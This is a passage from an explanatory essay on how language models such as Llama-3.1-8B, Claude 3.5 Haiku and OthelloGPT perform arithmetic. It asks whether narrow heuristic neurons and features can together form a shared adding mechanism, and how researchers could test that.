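The connections selected for digits work almost as well as those selected for number words. The connections for spelling out an expression do only slightly worse, although that task involves no calculation. Much of what transfers may therefore be general handling of numbers and expressions. Kisako and colleagues suspect that selecting a fixed 2.5% of connections includes some that the spelling task doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest set that recovers 85% of performance on its own task, in Qwen3-8B, the spelling sets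 transferred less well.

They also observed that two tasks can share few connections and still do well with each other's sets, perhaps because a few shared connections account for much of the performance. Jaccard overlap doesn't measure this because it counts every connection or neuron equally. The overlap of 0.069 for Italian could therefore include the neurons that matter most for adding.

The most direct evidence would come from the method that Feucht and colleagues used for months of the year. In this case, it would mean copying the total from a solved sum in Spanish words into an unrelated sum in digits and seeing whether the model writes that total as a number. De Varda and colleagues copied activations only between problems in the same language, and Kisako and colleagues transferred a selection of connections but no activations. For other languages, the evidence supports shared neurons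 that affect the answer, but it doesn't yet show that a total can carry over from sums in one language to sums in another.

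## Can a set of narrow rules also be a shared adding mechanism?

Most of the features and neurons that researchers have linked to arithmetic follow simple rules, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Some writers conclude from this that language models have no general way to add. Yet several of these units affect the answer in more than one kind of text, which other writers take as a sign of a single adding mechanism with many uses. The two findings are compatible because a rule can cover few pairs of numbers and still apply in many contexts.

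### Two kinds of breadth

A feature can apply to few pairs of numbers and still be used in different contexts. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active for only 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it also helps to produce the year in a journal citation. By contrast, a group of neurons that could add any two numbers correctly, but only after a dollar sign, would handle every sum without being shared across contexts.

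The table places four findings on both scales. The last column includes only contexts in which changing the units affected the answer.

| Unit | Number pairs covered | Contexts with a measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku feature for 6 and 9 | 1% of two-digit sums | plain sums, one citation |
| Llama3-8B neurons for a given range of answers, such as 150 to 180 | about 9% of subtraction problems in this example | bare problems |
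| Llama-3.1-8B neuron for two even numbers, with its partner for odd totals | 25% for the first neuron | months |
| All 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B | most sums of numbers up to 100 | plain sums, months, weekdays, hours |

The neuron for two even numbers would fit easily into the catalogue of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues compiled. It can't add by itself, but it is one of the 28 neurons that, according to Feucht and colleagues, account for most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to four different tasks. So neurons that each follow a narrow rule can together form a shared adding mechanism.

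Nikankin and colleagues remark that no heuristic is likely to generalise to every result in arithmetic. That is true of each unit in the table, but it does not settle what a set of units can do together.

### What reuse saves

The ten digits form 55 pairs if order doesn't matter, ten of equal digits and 45 of different ones. A model that stores the last digit of each pair's sum therefore needs 55 entries, or 100 if it stores 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 separately. With these entries, it can get the last digit right in all 10,000 two-digit sums. It could do the same for whole numbers of any length, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added.

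Now suppose the model has to add in five contexts: plain sums, citations, tables, code and clock times. If each context has its own rules, the model must learn the 55 entries five times, for a total of 275. If the contexts share rules, it learns the entries once and then connects each context to them with at most 20 links, one for each possible last digit of each of the two numbers.

These counts are idealised and omit the rules needed for the size of the total. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model, so a real collection is much larger than 55.

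Reuse may save even more in training examples. To learn 6 + 9 separately for citations, a model needs enough citations in which the volume number ends in 6 and the journal was founded in a year ending in 0. If the rules are shared, it can learn 6 + 9 from sums or receipts and apply it to a journal that rarely appears in its training data.

A model also has less to learn for the month questions if it adds first. Twelve starting months and steps of up to 24 months make 288 questions, but the model then needs only a number for each month and a month for each total from 2 to 36, or 47 items. Llama-3.1-8B gets most questions with totals above 24 wrong, so it evidently has not learned all 47 reliably.

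*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) calls a representation fractured if a network encodes one principle several times when once would do, and entangled if things that should be independent interfere with one another. Its main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People evolved one by repeatedly choosing among images, and the other learned to copy the result by gradient descent. Changing a weight in the evolved network usually alters both sides of the skull together, while changing one in the trained network nearly always breaks the symmetry. Nobody could discover this difference from the output alone, because the two pictures are identical.

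The paper then examines language models for signs of fracture. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three attempts. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. The paper presents this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for different objects, while noting that GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. But two prompts can't establish that, because a shared adder would also give a wrong total if an earlier part of the model passed it the wrong numbers.

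Its other arithmetic evidence comes from Nikankin and colleagues and from Claude's addition of 36 and 59, including the rule that something near 40 plus something near 50 is near 92. This rule covers only a narrow range of numbers. But fracture means needless duplication, and in the citation experiment one lookup feature did the same job in two contexts, so that part of Claude's arithmetic seems to be reused as it should be. The lookup table itself may still be fractured. A model with separate entries for 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would fail to represent a symmetry of addition, much as the trained network failed to represent the symmetry of the skull.

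### When is a list of rules a method?

The same dispute arose over OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello, and it predicts which moves are legal next. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers edit those activations until the probes indicate a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on the new board. So OthelloGPT's predictions depend on an internal representation of the board.

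*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 et al., 2024) examines individual rules that the model follows to compute and use this board. One rule applies when a player has just taken square A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. It pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons detect arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three layers identified about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

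The best guess in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* is that the model uses only independent rules, though the researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm as well. Even if that guess is right, narrow rules can produce a shared internal variable, because these rules jointly maintain a single representation of the board that other rules use to find legal moves.

A reader commenting on the post questions the contrast between rules and algorithms, pointing out that a standard design for a fast electronic adder also consists of simple logical operations working in parallel. Anyone who examined its parts one at a time would see many local checks and no algorithm. The reader suggests asking instead whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. For the 55 digit pairs, "add the digits and keep the last digit of the result" would generate the list. Even if a network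 memorised every entry separately, the complete table would still be a correct method for finding last digits.

Another comment gives a possible reason why OthelloGPT's rules apply only to particular squares. The model has to check every square of the board before it outputs a move. Even a rule that worked anywhere on the board would have to run many times at once, so the model would need many copies of it.

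A transformer can reuse an adder across contexts more easily than within one calculation. It applies the same MLP weights at every token position, so the neurons that add at the equals sign of a sum are also available just before the year in a citation. But each layer runs only once per token. If a model has to add two numbers and then add a third to the result before it outputs anything, the neurons in layer 18 can't run again on their own output. The model needs more adding neurons in a later layer, or a way to add all three numbers at once.

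*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than the OthelloGPT post. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or a logical rule. Later layers use the outputs of earlier heuristics, and a network generalises when it combines heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. On this view, a shared adder is just a group of heuristics that works in many combinations.

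The essay allows rules to build on one another, whereas the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe contribute to the answer largely independently. Ameisen and colleagues found features building on one another in Claude, where suppressing an early feature also weakened later ones. Llama's 28 neurons partly fit both descriptions. They are all in one layer, so none of them can take input from another, and their contributions add up. But they depend on earlier layers for the two numbers, and later layers turn their total into a month or an hour.

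The essay acknowledges as its main weakness that one can break any computation into simple functions if the bag can be any size, which makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable. Its more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. The essay also warns that researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures, which biases the evidence in the hypothesis's favour. The hypothesis does not predict whether citations and sums share their rules, since a bag could contain one set of rules or several.

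### From a shared total to a unified model

Reuse across contexts suggests a further conclusion, that the model has one internal representation of a quantity rather than a separate set of associations for each kind of text. The argument has four steps:

1. In several contexts, the model computes a total in the same form and at the same point in its processing.
2. Later parts of the model use this total to produce whatever the text needs, such as a year or a month.
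3. A change to the total therefore changes all the answers that depend on it, and does so consistently.
4. If a model is organised like this, success in one context is a reason to trust it in others.

The best evidence for the first step is that totals can be moved between sums and calendar questions at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. This layer may not be the only place where the model adds. Llama still answered half of the hours questions correctly with the 28 neurons switched off. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, cite a more extreme case, in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task, penalising connections that earlier searches had used. They found several sets with little overlap, each sufficient by itself.

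The argument can still hold despite this objection because it depends on a common total, not a unique set of neurons. Different neurons can add their contributions to the same directions in the residual stream, and later layers may not distinguish between those contributions. But if some routes produce the answer without using those directions, changing the total at layer 18 will not affect those routes.

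The second step holds only partly for Llama. It often computes the correct total for a month question but gives the wrong month, since a correct total helps little where the model hasn't learned to convert it to a month.

The third step has had few direct tests. Feucht and colleagues moved totals between plain sums and three calendar tasks, and Lindsey and colleagues swapped one lookup feature in one citation. These experiments changed activations during a single run, so they show that each task can use the altered total, but not how one permanent change to the model's weights would affect all the tasks.

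Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, analyse what such a change should do. They suppose that a model handles similar cases with a shared internal component, which they call a lifted state. In each case, the component contributes a fixed vector φ multiplied by its activation a. For two cases e and e′, training changes these contributions by Δv(e) and Δv(e′), and Park and Choi prove that

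‖Δv(e) − Δv(e′)‖ ≤ ε₂‖φ₂‖ + ε₁‖φ₁‖

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are upper limits on the difference between the two activations before and after training, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the component's vectors at those times. If the activations never differ by more than 0.05 and both vectors have length 10, the two changes can differ by at most 1. If the activations are identical at both times, the two changes are also identical.

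This consistency can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a journal skipped a year, so that volume 36 appeared in 1996 instead of 1995. If training on its citations altered the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model might start to answer 96 to "36+59=". It would be better to change only the features for that journal. Park and Choi tested a related problem by teaching models a broad rule about remainders and later introducing an exception. The models often applied the original rule to unfamiliar cases, as intended, but failed to confine the exception to the right cases. This happened both when the researchers retrained the models and when they gave the examples in the prompt.

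Park and Choi measured only the models' answers and acknowledge that finding the shared states would require examining and altering the models' internals. Changes could also spread because the prompts share other features, such as wording. The results are consistent with shared components but don't locate an adding mechanism.

### How much trust does a shared adder justify?

Queloz and Beckmann defend a qualified version of the fourth step. They describe language models as polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to an output and may combine, compete or replace one another. In their view, a general addition circuit justifies broader trust than a mechanism for one kind of question, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer.

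They also warn against two mistaken inferences. The first is that a model has no sound method because one of its calculations uses a crude heuristic. Claude's addition of 36 and 59 is their counterexample, because its vague rules together identify the answer. The second is that a model with a sound circuit for some cases must be guessing wherever that circuit is inactive. It may have another circuit that works just as well. Low overlap between sums in digits and sums in Italian words is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a sound method for Italian. Its low accuracy in Italian is better evidence of a problem.

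Queloz and Beckmann are rather generous about the Llama result when they write that the model performs all kinds of addition in a circuit of 28 neurons, and that later layers apply a modulo 12 operation to get the month. The 28 neurons are all in layer 18 and do only part of the work, and the many errors for large totals suggest that the conversion to months is not a general modulo operation. The experiments also did not test subtracting months, so they give no basis for trusting Llama to do it.

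The paper's distinction between depth and hold is more helpful. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry behind a model's understanding is, and hold is how reliably the model uses that circuitry and bases its answer on it. Coverage of number pairs mainly concerns depth, and use across contexts mainly concerns hold.

Several known failures seem to be problems of hold. When Llama and similar models solve sums written in words, they almost always fail if the neurons that matter for digits contribute little. Queloz and Beckmann would call this dormancy, meaning that the model has suitable circuitry but doesn't activate it. When those neurons contribute strongly and the answer is still wrong, the model may have applied them to the wrong numbers, or other mechanisms may have outweighed them. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by the answer alone.

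### What happens with unfamiliar numbers?

A mechanism could work in every context and still fail outside the range of numbers that occurred in training. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect this possibility with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the puzzle, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite list of past answers can determine which rule the person was following.

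Barman and colleagues report that models trained on additions up to a certain number of digits are nearly perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapses beyond it. Six methods from earlier research extended the range, some considerably, but accuracy still dropped sharply eventually. Barman and colleagues also gave existing models an explicit rule for adding one digit at a time and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to zero. At five digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right but carried out the prescribed steps correctly in only 24 of those.

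These tests differ greatly from single-step addition, because a model that writes out 35 steps can lose its place or miscopy a digit even if it adds every pair of digits correctly. Barman and colleagues accept that such limits could cause a gradual decline, but they take the sudden collapse as the sign that a model hasn't learned the rule. The distinction is not always clear, because a small chance of error at each step can ruin most long calculations.

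Another of their experiments separates choosing the right calculation from carrying it out. Models wrote a general formula for a word problem, then applied it to a new story with different numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then answered 181 of those 191 correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the range of the numbers. The formulas were the same, so the additional errors came from applying them.

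Such failures would be evidence against an adder with unlimited range, but not against a shared one. If two contexts use the same adder, both should start to fail at about the same numbers, unless something else fails first. Llama becomes unreliable on month questions at totals where it makes few errors in plain sums, so the limit there seems to come from the conversion to months rather than the adder.

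The citation experiment gives a small piece of evidence in the other direction. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 using numbers below 100, but it also works when one number is a twentieth-century year, so its rule about last digits evidently extends beyond the range they had mapped. The features for approximate size can't extend in the same way, because "near 36 plus near 60" doesn't help with 1959.

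### Observations that could separate the two pictures

A model with separate rules for each context can give the same correct answers as a model with a shared adder. The two should behave differently when researchers alter or extend them, and their mistakes should sometimes differ too.

| Observation | Separate rules | Shared adder | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a total from one context to another | the total has no orderly effect | the answer matches the total in the new context | works between sums and calendar questions in Llama |
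| Disable the same adding units in every context | the damage is mostly in one context | all contexts suffer | accuracy falls in all four Llama tasks, but not to zero |
| Compare errors on the same pairs of numbers | errors are mostly unrelated | some errors recur in every context | a model often fails in one format and succeeds in another |
| Teach a new context with a few examples | unpractised digit pairs fail | all digit pairs work once the context is connected | no direct test in the Claude or Llama studies |

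The third comparison needs care because a model with a shared adder won't necessarily make the same errors in every context. It may misread a word problem and add the wrong numbers, yet solve the same sum correctly in Python. Comparing the wrong answers themselves would be more informative. If a model answers 73 to "47+36=" and to the equivalent program and word problem, the mistake may come from a common source. Even then, separate adders could each have learned to omit the carry. Researchers could check by altering the shared neurons and testing whether all three wrong answers change in the same way.

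For the fourth comparison, one could invent a journal and train a model on a few of its citations, leaving out every volume number ending in 6. If the journal began in 1943 and published one volume a year, volume 36 would have appeared in 1978. A model that connects the journal to an existing adder should still be able to date volume 36, whereas a model that learns new rules for each last digit would have no rule for numbers ending in 6.

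The two views also suggest different remedies for arithmetic errors. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, because a model can learn simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them. Queloz and Beckmann would first ask whether the model already has a sound method that it isn't using. If so, training it further on when to use that method, or giving it more space to write out its steps, might be enough. Both could be right about different errors. A model that can't add longer numbers may need a better way of adding, but changing Llama's addition neurons is unlikely to help with a question about months when the model has already computed the correct total.
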